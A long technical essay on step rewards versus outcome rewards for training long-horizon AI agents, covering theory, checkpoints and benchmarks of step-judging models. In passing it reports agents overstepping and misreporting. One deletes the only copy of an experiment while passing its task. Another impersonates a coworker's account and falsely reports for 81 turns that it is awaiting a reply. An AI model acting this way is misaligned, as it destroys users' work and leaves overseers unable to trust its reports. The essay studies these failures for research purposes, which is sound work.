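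Emadi also argues that training affects η. An agent has to vary its actions to discover better ones, usually by sampling them more randomly, and this variation makes it harder to trace an outcome to an early step.

The theory may explain an earlier observation by Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024). Some training methods use a second network to predict the value at each point in a run. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained such networks on outcomes, the predictions for early reasoning steps became almost identical, whatever the steps contained. Emadi considers this the best possible prediction when outcomes carry so little information about early steps, but it could also be a failure of the network. Kazemnejad and colleagues got better training results by running new continuations from intermediate points and counting how many succeeded, a method that relies on outcomes alone.

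### More runs, or more checkpoints

Emadi considers whether many runs from the same starting point could overcome the fading. If their outcomes have correlation ρ, then W runs are worth

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, 10 runs are worth 3.6 independent runs and 500 are worth 5. In a test with a language model on grade-school mathematics, the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 solutions were worth about 2.2.

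If an agent samples its runs of one task separately, their outcomes are independent given the task. The correlation in the mathematics test probably arose from pooling easy problems, on which most attempts succeed, with hard ones, on which most fail. GRPO removes the difficulty shared by runs of the same task by subtracting the group's mean reward. Extra runs of a task improve the estimate for that task, but they help much less in predicting how the agent would do on other tasks. Learning that takes a greater variety of tasks.

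Checkpoints are more powerful because they reduce the number of steps between an action and the feedback on it. A check at step 100 gives feedback on step 90 after ten steps, however long the rest of the task is. If every step blurs the difference equally, m checkpoints work best when spaced evenly, which makes the longest unchecked stretch H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. A 1,000-step task would need 9 checkpoints if the critical horizon were 110 steps, and 31 if it were 32. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 when the checkpoints were bunched early, bunched late or placed at random.

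A task needs more checkpoints in the parts where outcomes more quickly stop showing the difference between good and bad steps. Emadi's rule places each checkpoint as late as possible while the available outcomes can still show whether every step since the last checkpoint was good. For the heat-pump agent, that might mean frequent checks during an exploratory search and fewer during a routine calculation. Checkpoints have to be closer together when the judge is fallible, because its errors also lose some information.

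The signal decay bound supports intermediate feedback in general, which doesn't have to score every step or come from a learned model. A failing software test, for example, can serve as a checkpoint. Learned step rewards are necessary only if no simpler method can supply that feedback.

Once steps have scores, the training method has to combine them, and adding them up can favour the worse agent. For example, one agent might get 99 of 100 steps right in every run but always ruin the result at the remaining step. Another might get all 100 steps right half the time and 90 right otherwise. The first would average 99 points and the second 95, even though only the second ever succeeds.

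Rewarding the probability that all steps are correct would fix this, but it makes early learning slow. In a 100-step task with 95% of steps correct, a small improvement in per-step reliability produces a training signal about 0.6% as strong as summed scores would give. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting weight to the all-correct measure. The logarithmic step rewards described earlier also avoid much of the problem.

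Among 50 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, Emadi found eight with a wrong answer even though an automatic check had passed at least 80% of their steps. In six of these, every step had passed, because the check covered intermediate calculations and missed errors in setting up the problem. The result is therefore better evidence that the step check was weak than that the scores were combined badly. Requiring every step to be correct is also too strict for agents, since they can fix some of their mistakes.

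### When longer tasks cost only moderately more

Other theorists have found outcome rewards much less limited. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study an agent that learns from a fixed collection of runs, each recorded with only a total reward, which they assume is the sum of unseen step rewards. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm that learns from step rewards.

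Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out, for example if the rewards overrate the heat-pump agent's searches and underrate its calculations but still add up to the correct total. Jia and colleagues show that this cancellation is limited if many runs pass through the same states. Some runs will reach the same sales table by a different search, and others will use the table differently. In those runs, the errors won't all cancel, so the totals won't match the final results.

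They prove that the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's average total reward by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of runs, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is now the small probability that the guarantee fails. The *coverage coefficient* C measures how well the data represents the policy the agent might adopt. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often that policy would take the action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, so a task twice as long needs up to eight times as many. This growth is *polynomial*, whereas the signal decay bound grows exponentially.

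*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for agents that gather their own data as they learn. Under a related coverage condition, the number of runs needed again grows with the cube of the task's length.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) compared learning from outcomes with learning from step rewards when the collection of runs is fixed. Learning from outcomes alone requires a number of runs that grows with H⁴, compared with H³ for step rewards, where H is the number of steps in a run. They proved that no algorithm can avoid the additional factor of H in the worst case. Their proof uses a task with two possible actions at each step and no uncertainty about what follows, so the additional factor comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number.

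Learning a 1,000-step task from final results could therefore take about 1,000 times as many runs as learning it from step rewards. But each run with step rewards needs 1,000 labels instead of one, so the two methods use a similar number of labels. Which method is cheaper depends on the relative prices of runs and labels. Labels may be the larger expense if a person must judge every step of a market report, while runs may cost more if the agent works for hours on each one.

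*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) finds a smaller difference under other assumptions. For a chain of n non-redundant reasoning steps, step supervision has an advantage of order n/log n. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 7 for 20 steps and about 145 for 1,000.

### Where the favourable results stop

The results of Jia and colleagues depend on what counts as the same state. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two options at each, and the data comes from an agent that chooses at random, while a better policy always takes the first option. The better policy's complete run is about 10³⁰ times as probable under that policy as in the data. But if earlier choices don't affect the state at step 60, the ratio for each state and action there is only 2, and the data covers the better policy well.

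For a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so two runs that differ in one early word never share a state after that word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting, coverage of states and actions is essentially the same as coverage of complete runs. The coefficient C can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

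Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Two heat-pump runs that have found the same sales table are in much the same position, even if one agent searched in German and the other in English. A network that treats these positions as similar can apply what it learns from one run to the other. How well agents do this in open-ended work is an empirical question.

Emadi's explanation for the disagreement with Jia and colleagues, that coverage worsens exponentially with length, seems incomplete. One of Emadi's examples has three conditions: on track, minor error, and fatal error. Each can follow any other with a probability of at least 10%, so the data would cover all three well. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially with length because the test compares final outcomes without using the conditions in between.

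Suppose a run switches between a good and a bad condition with 5% probability at each step. Being in the good condition forty steps before the end then raises the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. Detecting this from outcomes alone would take about 9,000 runs in each condition. A learner that can identify the condition at every step could estimate the switching rate from a few hundred steps, then work backwards from the end to calculate the rough size of the effect. Recognising the condition is the hard part, and a model must learn to do it from later outcomes or from some other judgement of the steps.

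Ren and Xie show that a task can also be hopeless when success requires every step to be right. Such a task is like a combination lock with H switches that opens only if all are set correctly. If the data comes from random settings, almost every attempt fails, and a failure doesn't show which switches were wrong. With 100 switches, an algorithm would need about 3 × 10²⁹ attempts to guarantee a good result. If the state recorded whether all earlier settings were right, the problem would become exponentially bad coverage, because random attempts would almost never reach the last switch without an error.

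The lock describes an agent that almost never succeeds at first. An agent with 99.3% per-step reliability would complete about half of its 100-step runs even if it never corrected a mistake, so it would have plenty of successes and failures to compare. The lock is therefore a poor model of improving from good to very high reliability.

Outcomes can be inadequate even when a task is short. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the number of runs needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of that number.

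Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from text logs whether an action helped or harmed, no matter how many runs are recorded. Suppose a hidden condition, such as the load on a server, determines which of two tools an agent uses, and every run succeeds. The first tool might have worked under either condition while the second would have failed under one of them, or the reverse. The logs would be identical in both cases. To find out, one has to restore the same situation and try both tools, which is the basis of some methods for deriving step rewards from outcomes.

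### If an error's trace fades, did the error matter?

One objection to the signal decay bound is that if later steps remove the trace of an early error from the outcome, the error can't have affected the outcome much. Emadi's mathematics supports this. Where the bound is tight, the effect of an early step on the chance of success shrinks in proportion to η^((H−t)/2), and the number of outcomes needed is the number normally needed to detect an effect of that size. If half of all runs succeed, a step at the edge of the horizon for a million outcomes changes the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points. But if a misread column always ruins the report, a handful of runs can be enough to detect the damage, even if the mistake occurred 900 steps before the end.

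How far the objection holds depends on why the trace fades. Suppose a run is either sound or spoiled and succeeds if it ends sound. At each step, a sound run becomes spoiled with probability f, and a spoiled one becomes sound again with probability u. An error that spoils the run d steps before the end then lowers the chance of success by

(1 − f − u)ᵈ

When repairs (u) cause the fading, the objection is right, because an error that the agent reliably corrects does little harm to the result. When other errors (f) cause it, the early error seems unimportant only because the run would probably have failed anyway. If 4.3% of steps spoil the run and nothing repairs it, as in the earlier estimate for terminal agents, an error 100 steps before the end lowers the chance of success by only about 1.2 percentage points. If only one step in 100,000 spoils the run, the same error lowers it by 99.9 points.

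Early mistakes therefore become easier to detect from the final result as the agent makes fewer mistakes elsewhere, but failures also become rarer. If an average of one step in 100,000 contains an error that spoils the result, the effect of such an error is still almost fully visible at the end of a 1,000-step task, but only about one run in 100 fails. For errors that nothing repairs, the main obstacle to very high reliability is then having few failures to learn from, rather than the errors' effects becoming hard to see.

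Small effects can still matter when there are many of them. If improving each of 1,000 steps raised the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, improving all of them might raise it by 50 points, but measuring the effect of any one step would take about eight million runs with the improvement and eight million without it. Whether this is a problem depends on how much the steps have in common. If they all depend on one habit, such as checking the headings of a table, changing that habit could change the success rate by up to 50 points, and a few dozen runs would reveal the effect. If the steps involve unrelated decisions, final results provide almost no guidance on each one. The same runs can test many decisions at once if the decisions vary independently, but millions of runs are still needed.

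The objection also assumes that the outcome includes everything that matters. The agent that deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment still passed its benchmark task. Training with GRPO on that run and some failed ones would have made the deletion more likely, along with every other step in that run.

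## What makes an intermediate step right, and how well can people and models tell?

A reward for single steps could have penalised that deletion immediately, but its designers would first have had to decide what makes a step good. Researchers use step scores to mean at least three things: that the step was correct, that it made progress, or that the run is now likely to succeed. The same step can score well on one of these and badly on another.

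### Correctness, progress and value

*Correctness* means that the agent's thought and action were right given the evidence it had at the time. A careful decision that turns out badly still counts as correct. Rahman and colleagues use this sense when they label mistakes.

*Value*, as before, is the probability that the agent eventually succeeds if it continues from this point with its current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise defines a PRM's step score as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. This score reflects the whole run so far, so a poor step can still score high if the run is going well.

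*Progress* is the change in value that a step brings. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, write it as

Δₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁

where vₜ is the value after step t. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final outcome (1 or 0) minus the value at the start. If an agent with a 60% chance of success does succeed, its steps share 40 percentage points of progress between them.

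The table below shows scores for six steps from a version of the heat-pump run in which the agent notices its mistake. The percentages are invented, and the agent starts with a 60% chance of success.

| Step | Correct on the evidence? | Progress (points) | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the trade association's press releases for sales figures and finds nothing | Yes | −2 | 58% |
| Finds the yearbook and opens the right table | Yes | +17 | 75% |
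| Misreads a column although its heading is visible | No | −45 | 30% |
| Calculates a growth rate from the misread figures, with no slip in the arithmetic | Debatable | 0 | 30% |
| Compares the figures with another source and corrects them | Yes | +45 | 75% |
| Writes down a supplier's market share without looking it up, and happens to be right | No | +5 | 80% |

The empty search was sensible, but it left the run slightly worse off. He and colleagues split each change in value into the effect of the action and the effect of what came back. Choosing this search might have raised the chance of success from 60% to 62%, because it was better than what the agent would usually do at that point. This two-point gain is the action's advantage. The empty result then lowered the chance to 58%, a four-point loss due to bad luck. Luck averages out over many similar searches, but the scores of a single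 run include it.

The lucky guess has the opposite problem. The agent had no evidence for it, so it was the wrong step to take, but it put a correct figure into the report. If the agent's guesses are right more often than its searches succeed, rewarding progress will train it to guess.

How much the misread column lowers the chance of success depends on the agent. If this agent checked every figure against a second source, the misreading might lower its chance of success only from 75% to 73%, but the misreading would be just as wrong. Progress and value therefore change as training changes the policy, while correctness stays the same.

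Judging a step by its progress or value misses damage that the final check doesn't cover. Deleting the only copy of the experiment would have counted as progress, because it freed disk space the agent needed. Correctness labels can miss such damage too. In the runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, 54% of the 65 unsafe actions were labelled "correct", presumably because the study counts an action as an error only if it leads away from solving the task.

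Measuring progress also takes many runs. He and colleagues studied agents that search a software repository for the files a bug report concerns. They restarted the agent from 190 points in 38 tasks, eight times from each, and found that the effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of reruns. With eight pass-or-fail results on either side of a step, and values near 50%, the estimated change has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so even the 45-point changes in the table would barely stand out from the noise. The researchers used a finer measure of success, the share of the right files found, but still couldn't locate the effects. They warn that annotators may consistently mark a step as defective even though it has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

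### Why open-ended steps are hard to judge

Necessary exploration often looks like failure. An agent that analyses an unfamiliar data file may guess a column name, get an error message, and learn the real name from it. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) collected steps of this kind from runs that went on to reach the right answer. They had three existing PRMs, built for mathematics or general reasoning, score these steps. The PRMs often gave them low scores, as if the errors were fatal. A search that uses such scores can discard a run just before it corrects itself.

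The same PRMs missed *silent errors*, in which code runs without an error message but produces a wrong result. In one case, an agent had to map the effect of proposed roads on deforestation and mark a risk zone 5.5 kilometres wide. The program output a message that the map had been saved, and the agent said the zone was on it, but the zone was missing. The PRM marked the step correct because it had read only the code and the success message, and nothing in either was wrong. The misread column in the yearbook is also a silent error. A language model chose better steps when Qiu and colleagues let it run its own code before scoring.

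These two weaknesses made the PRMs worse than a simple vote. Qiu and colleagues used them to choose among 16 attempts at each task in DABStep, a set of data-analysis problems. Taking the most common answer solved 38.0% of the tasks, compared with 34.2% for GenPRM, 34.0% for ThinkPRM, and 29.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, by far the largest of the three PRMs. On the hard tasks, a smaller mathematics PRM's success rate fell from 20.9% to 14.6% when it chose among 16 attempts instead of four. Apparently, the extra attempts mainly gave it more chances to pick a convincing wrong one. Qiu and colleagues then trained a PRM specifically for data analysis, which did beat the vote.

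The value of some steps depends on what the agent does later. For example, downloading a list of heat-pump suppliers is useful only if the agent ends up using the list. *GPRM* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether each step is valid in itself, whether it serves the goal, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The last check requires the later steps, so scoring a candidate step during a run means first extending it into a complete run.

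Seeing later steps can also distort a judge's assessment of a step. A study by He and colleagues varied how much of a run the judges could see, and the judges systematically blamed different steps when they could see later ones. Later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged, so a judge who reads them tends to confuse the quality of the decision with what happened afterwards.

The symptoms of an error can appear long after the error itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the failures in 95 runs by teams of agents to their origins. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom typically became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A judge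 would therefore often have had the evidence it needed to catch the mistake, but many steps away from it.

Open-ended goals also leave room for interpretation. The company that ordered the heat-pump report asked for "annual sales", which could mean units shipped, units installed, or revenue. If the agent knowingly uses units shipped, readers may disagree about whether that is a mistake, a reasonable choice, or a reasonable choice that needs a footnote. Wang and colleagues traced 13 of the 95 failures they examined to the stage when the goal, constraints and division of work were still being settled.

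Finally, a failure may not belong to any one step. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting was sensible at first, but no particular turn turned it into a mistake. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that agents often fail by omission, for example by not gathering enough evidence. If the heat-pump agent never checks its figures against a second source, it is unclear which step should get the penalty.

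### Choosing the better of two actions

Asking a judge only which of two possible actions is better avoids several of these difficulties. For *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 984 such pairs from four existing tests of tool-using agents. For some pairs, they followed a known good solution up to a certain step and had a model propose a different action there. For others, they let an agent attempt the whole task, then had a language model find the first wrong step in a failed run and write a correction.

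In one pair, a user wants some files copied to a backup folder. The wrong action tries to copy them directly, using their full path. The right one first changes to the folder that contains them, because the copying tool works only within the current folder. Both actions show that the agent understood the request, so only a judge who considers the tool's rules can tell which is right.

Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Four PRMs trained for mathematics or web navigation scored between 49.2% and 52.8%, so their training hardly carried over. General-purpose language models did much better, with 75.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 74.4% for GPT-5, and 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best result, 78.6%, came from a small model that Li and colleagues had trained on pairs from two of the same four sources. When Li and colleagues used the models to choose among eight attempts by an agent,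 models that had scored below 50% often made the agent's results worse.

Some of the labels look doubtful, however. Li and colleagues had three language models confirm that the action labelled right was better, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 approved pairs. Yet on the pairs from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, GPT-5 picked the action labelled right only 44.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 45.9%, although both had helped approve the labels. It may be easier to agree that a given correction is an improvement than to pick the better action without being told which it is.

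### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench* has human labels for every step of 1,000 complete runs, 8,509 steps in total. Five agents, ranging from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks. The tasks involved answering questions using several Wikipedia articles, researching on the web, calling software functions, and serving customers in conversation.

Each step has one of three labels:

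- **+1** if it is correct and clearly advances the task.
- **0** if it is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid web address that fails to load.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, for example because it misinterprets a result, breaks a rule, or repeats a failed action without changing anything important.

The label +1 thus combines correctness with progress. Other benchmarks are simpler. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes CUAStepBench, which covers 177 computer applications and gives each step one of only two labels.

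A further rule covers the debatable row in the table above. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to something unrelated. The heat-pump agent's growth rate would get −1, but its search for suppliers could get +1. In a test on web research tasks, models acting as judges scored steps with and without this rule, and the scores helped choose among eight attempts. Dropping the rule lowered the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third, weaker one. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 53 tasks, so the largest difference amounts to seven tasks.

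Even these careful instructions mix different meanings of a good step. The judge is supposed to use only the information available up to that point. But a false statement can get 0 instead of −1 if nothing later relies on it, which the judge can know only with hindsight.

Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, then settled their differences by discussion. They could consult labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To check this, a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without the suggestions, and their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of the steps.

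The benchmark's developers then tested 20 language models as judges. *First error found* is the share of all runs in which the judge named the same first error as the experts, or correctly reported no error. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before answering.

| Judge | Step labels matched | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
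| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking (2507 version) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Based on the published label shares, a judge that called every step correct would match roughly 63% of the labels. On the function-calling tasks, it would match about 77%, a higher share than 17 of the 20 models achieved.

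The models leaned towards "correct". Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest proprietary and open models, both overused this label, Qwen more than Gemini. The models had the most trouble with neutral steps, and when they mislabelled one, they usually called it correct. This is understandable, because whether such a step is useful often depends on what the agent does next, and most steps in a typical run are fine. But training an agent on these scores would reward it for many steps that achieved nothing and some that did harm.

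The labels also show that an agent's share of correct steps is a poor measure of its ability. The smallest agent completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it gave up early on difficult tasks, before making many further mistakes.

### Finding the first mistake in a long run

Rahman and colleagues turned part of their collection into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which has 44,341 steps across 1,423 runs: 600 of software repair, 721 of computer use in a terminal, and 102 of biological data analysis. The judge reads a whole run and names the earliest step that is an error by the earlier three-part definition, or answers that there is none. The first mistake in a failed software run comes at step 18 on average, but its position varies widely, so a judge can't do well by always guessing the same step.

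Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved their disagreements. Rahman and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first mistake. The 89.1% agreement in *AgentProcessBench* corresponds to a kappa of 0.767, because two people labelling at random in the same proportions would agree on about 53% of the steps.

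None of six frontier models found the exact step in even a third of the failed software or terminal runs.

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within 3 steps | Biology: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
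| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

The best judges came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs. That would help a person looking for a bug, but a step reward that is three steps off penalises a good step and leaves the bad one unpenalised.

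These figures measure both whether a judge detects a mistake and whether it identifies the right step, because reporting no mistake in a failed run also counts as missing the step. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in only 31.7% of the failed software runs. When it did, it named the right step about 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude therefore came last in large part because it seldom reported a mistake. GPT-5.5 had the opposite bias. It reported a mistake in 82% of the failed software runs, but the published rates imply that it also did so in 55% of the correct ones.

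### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

The best scores on *AgentProcessBench* (65.8%) and TRAVERSE (26.8% or 32.3%) measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. *AgentProcessBench* gives a judge credit for recognising a run without errors, and nearly half of its runs were successful. The TRAVERSE figures cover only failed runs.

Rahman and colleagues report how often each judge raised false alarms, which is enough to calculate its TRAVERSE score by the *AgentProcessBench* method and put both benchmarks on the same scale. Gemini 3 Flash is the best model for this comparison because it was tested on both, although perhaps with different settings.

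| Runs | Average steps | Gemini 3 Flash | A judge that never reports an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentProcessBench* | 8.5 | 65.8% | not reported |
| TRAVERSE, biology | 8.9 | 77% | 63% |
| TRAVERSE, software | 32 | 38% | 49% |
| TRAVERSE, terminal | 34 | 35% | 25% |

On the short biology runs, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as on *AgentProcessBench*. On runs almost four times as long, its score fell by about half, and in software it did worse than a judge that never reports an error. By the same calculation, so did the other five models. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, because the biology sample is small and mostly free of mistakes, and the kinds of work differ. But within *AgentProcessBench*, the share of first errors found also fell on the longest quarter of runs, by 11 to 22 percentage points depending on the model.

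The wording of the judges' instructions may also have contributed. In TRAVERSE, judges were told that an error must directly contribute to a wrong outcome. The human annotators' definition included mistakes that an agent later repairs, so a judge that followed its instructions closely could have skipped an early mistake that the annotators marked.

Failed runs contain many mistakes that aren't decisive. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every error in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, about 7.6 per run. Apart from the one decisive error in each run, the agents later repaired 62% of the errors, and another 7% stayed unrepaired but did no harm. Qi and colleagues therefore look for the earliest *decisive error*, a step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had got it and everything after it right. Wang and colleagues compared their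 results with human labels of decisive errors and found that, in 37 of 88 runs, the fault had entered before the labelled step.

Models struggle to find decisive errors in long runs. Qi and colleagues assembled 486 failed runs and gave them to seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, the best model found the decisive error 52.5% of the time. On software runs, which averaged 120 steps, the best models found it 17.4% of the time, and a more elaborate system that traced each error's consequences found it 24.4% of the time.

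Most of the models in these tests now have successors, and there seem to be no published results on how well the latest ones judge agents' steps. They may well do better. In *AgentProcessBench*, models that were good at telling whether a run had succeeded were usually also good at judging its steps (a correlation of 0.81). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that training improved models of 4 and 8 billion parameters by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points at finding first errors on the same benchmark. Those models had started at around 45%, so they remained well behind Gemini 3 Flash.

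### What disagreement between people implies

Human annotators mostly agree on the labels for long runs, so disagreement about the labels does not explain the models' poor results. The TRAVERSE annotators' kappa of 0.73 means they agreed on the first mistake in at least 73% of cases, since kappa is never higher than the plain rate of agreement. The best models matched the final labels in about 30%. People also found long software runs harder, and the annotators who looked for decisive errors reached a kappa of 0.67 on them, compared with 0.91 on customer-service runs. Even so, models could improve a great deal before the quality of human labels became the main limit.

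Disagreement between experts eventually limits how accurately a judge can be measured. Experts who agree on 89.1% of steps disagree on about one step in nine. If every step had one true label and each expert erred independently, each would be wrong on nearly 6% of steps, and a perfect judge measured against one expert's labels would appear to be wrong just as often. Settling disagreements by discussion improves the labels, but nobody knows how many errors remain, since two experts can make the same mistake. Labels of this quality cannot show that a judge errs on only one step in 1,000, let alone one in 100,000. The lower rate is how often the agent itself can make a fatal error if it is to meet a 99% success target on a 1,000-step task.

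In open-ended work, some steps may have no true label. For example, after two failed searches for suppliers' market shares, a third search could be diligence or a waste of time, and two experienced analysts might never agree which. Adding more annotators would give a more precise measure of this disagreement but wouldn't resolve it.

A reliable agent does not need perfect scores on such steps, because per-step reliability concerns only errors that could spoil the result. Whether a redundant search gets 0 or +1 matters little. The published agreement rates don't measure how often experts disagree about serious errors. Experts might disagree less about narrower questions. For example, two people who see the yearbook will hardly ever disagree about whether the report's figure comes from the column headed "installed", even if they disagree about whether opening the yearbook was the best next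 step.

Researchers can also test judges on runs where the right answer is known in advance. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses tool-using runs whose labels are correct by construction, so any error a judge reports in a clean run is a false alarm. One way to make such a test is to insert a known fault into a copy of a clean run. This avoids disputes between annotators, but an inserted fault may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

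## How can step rewards be learned from outcomes?

Expert labels for single steps are expensive and models' labels are often wrong, so many developers derive step rewards from final results instead. The heat-pump agent could attempt the same report many times while someone judges only the finished reports. A model then learns which steps tend to lead to good reports. The step rewards contain no evidence beyond those judgments, but they can still be useful because the model can apply what it learned from one run to similar steps in another and score a step before the run is over.

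### Running the agent again from the same point

The most direct way to measure the value of a step is to return to it, let the agent continue from there many times, and count the successes. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method for mathematics, labels steps this way. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeeded, while a hard label is 1 if any succeeded and 0 otherwise. Hard labels overestimate the value of a step. Soft labels can make a good step look bad on a difficult problem, because a weak model may still fail after it.

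Hard labels give a developer almost no information about an agent that usually succeeds. Suppose misreading a column lowers the chance of success from 99% to 50%. If 16 continuations were sampled after the misreading, at least one would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, so the misreading would nearly always get the same label as a correct reading.

Soft labels preserve the difference, but small differences take many continuations to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of success after two possible actions. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs about

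n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

continuations of each action.

| Success after the worse action | Success after the better action | Continuations of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 15 |
| 90% | 95% | 430 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 47,000 |

In the last three rows, the better action halves the risk of failure, and each additional nine of reliability makes the comparison take about ten times as much computation. Comparing two actions at every step of a 1,000-step task at 99% reliability would take about 4.7 billion continuation steps, which is too many for any developer to label a run this way. A reward model can learn from a few continuations at each of many steps if it can identify which steps are alike.

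Errors that ruin the result take far fewer runs to find. If an action lowers the chance of success from 99% to 30%, four continuations of each action are enough by the same formula. Binary search can also locate the fatal error in a failed run. In a run of 1,000 steps, if continuations from step 500 still succeed, the error came later, so the next test starts from step 750. Ten such tests narrow the search to one step, which takes 50 partial runs at five continuations per test. Zhang describes a similar divide-and-conquer strategy in OmegaPRM, another method for mathematics. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 100 runs to produce one failure to search, so this method can find the fatal errors of even a very reliable agent.

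The search assumes that the value drops once and stays low, so it would not work for the many failed runs that Rahman and colleagues found had gone wrong gradually. It also assumes that one can return to step 500. Zhang distinguishes between giving a model the earlier text again, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment. For a mathematics problem, the text is nearly all that one has to restore. For the heat-pump agent, one would also have to restore its files and the web pages as they were, and one could not undo the emails it had sent. Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical, to measure how much their results differ by chance.

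### Averaging the runs that pass through a step

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids going back at all. The method is called AgentPRM, like the one by Xi and colleagues, but the two work differently. Choudhury's version has the agent attempt each task several times from the start and stores the runs in a table. Each entry is a state (the full history of observations and actions) together with the action the agent took next. The label for that entry is the average result of all the runs that passed through it:

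Q̂(s, a) = average final reward of the runs in which the agent took action a in state s

The formula in the paper also discounts later rewards. A PRM learns to predict these labels, and the agent then trains against the PRM's scores while staying close to its previous policy. The cycle repeats with new runs from the improved agent.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in at most 30 actions. A 3-billion-parameter model started with a 64.9% success rate on 134 unseen games. Over three cycles of 10,000 runs each, its success rate rose to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. When the agent also proposed 16 responses at every turn and took the one the PRM scored highest, it reached 91.0%, which is four more games.

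These results show that an agent can improve with step rewards learned purely from outcomes. How much the step rewards contributed is unclear, because Choudhury did not train a comparison agent directly on the outcomes with a method such as GRPO. The results also depended on what the agent tried during training. With the first PRM unchanged, starting half of the practice from situations an expert had reached raised the first cycle's result from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to explore different strategies raised it to 84%.

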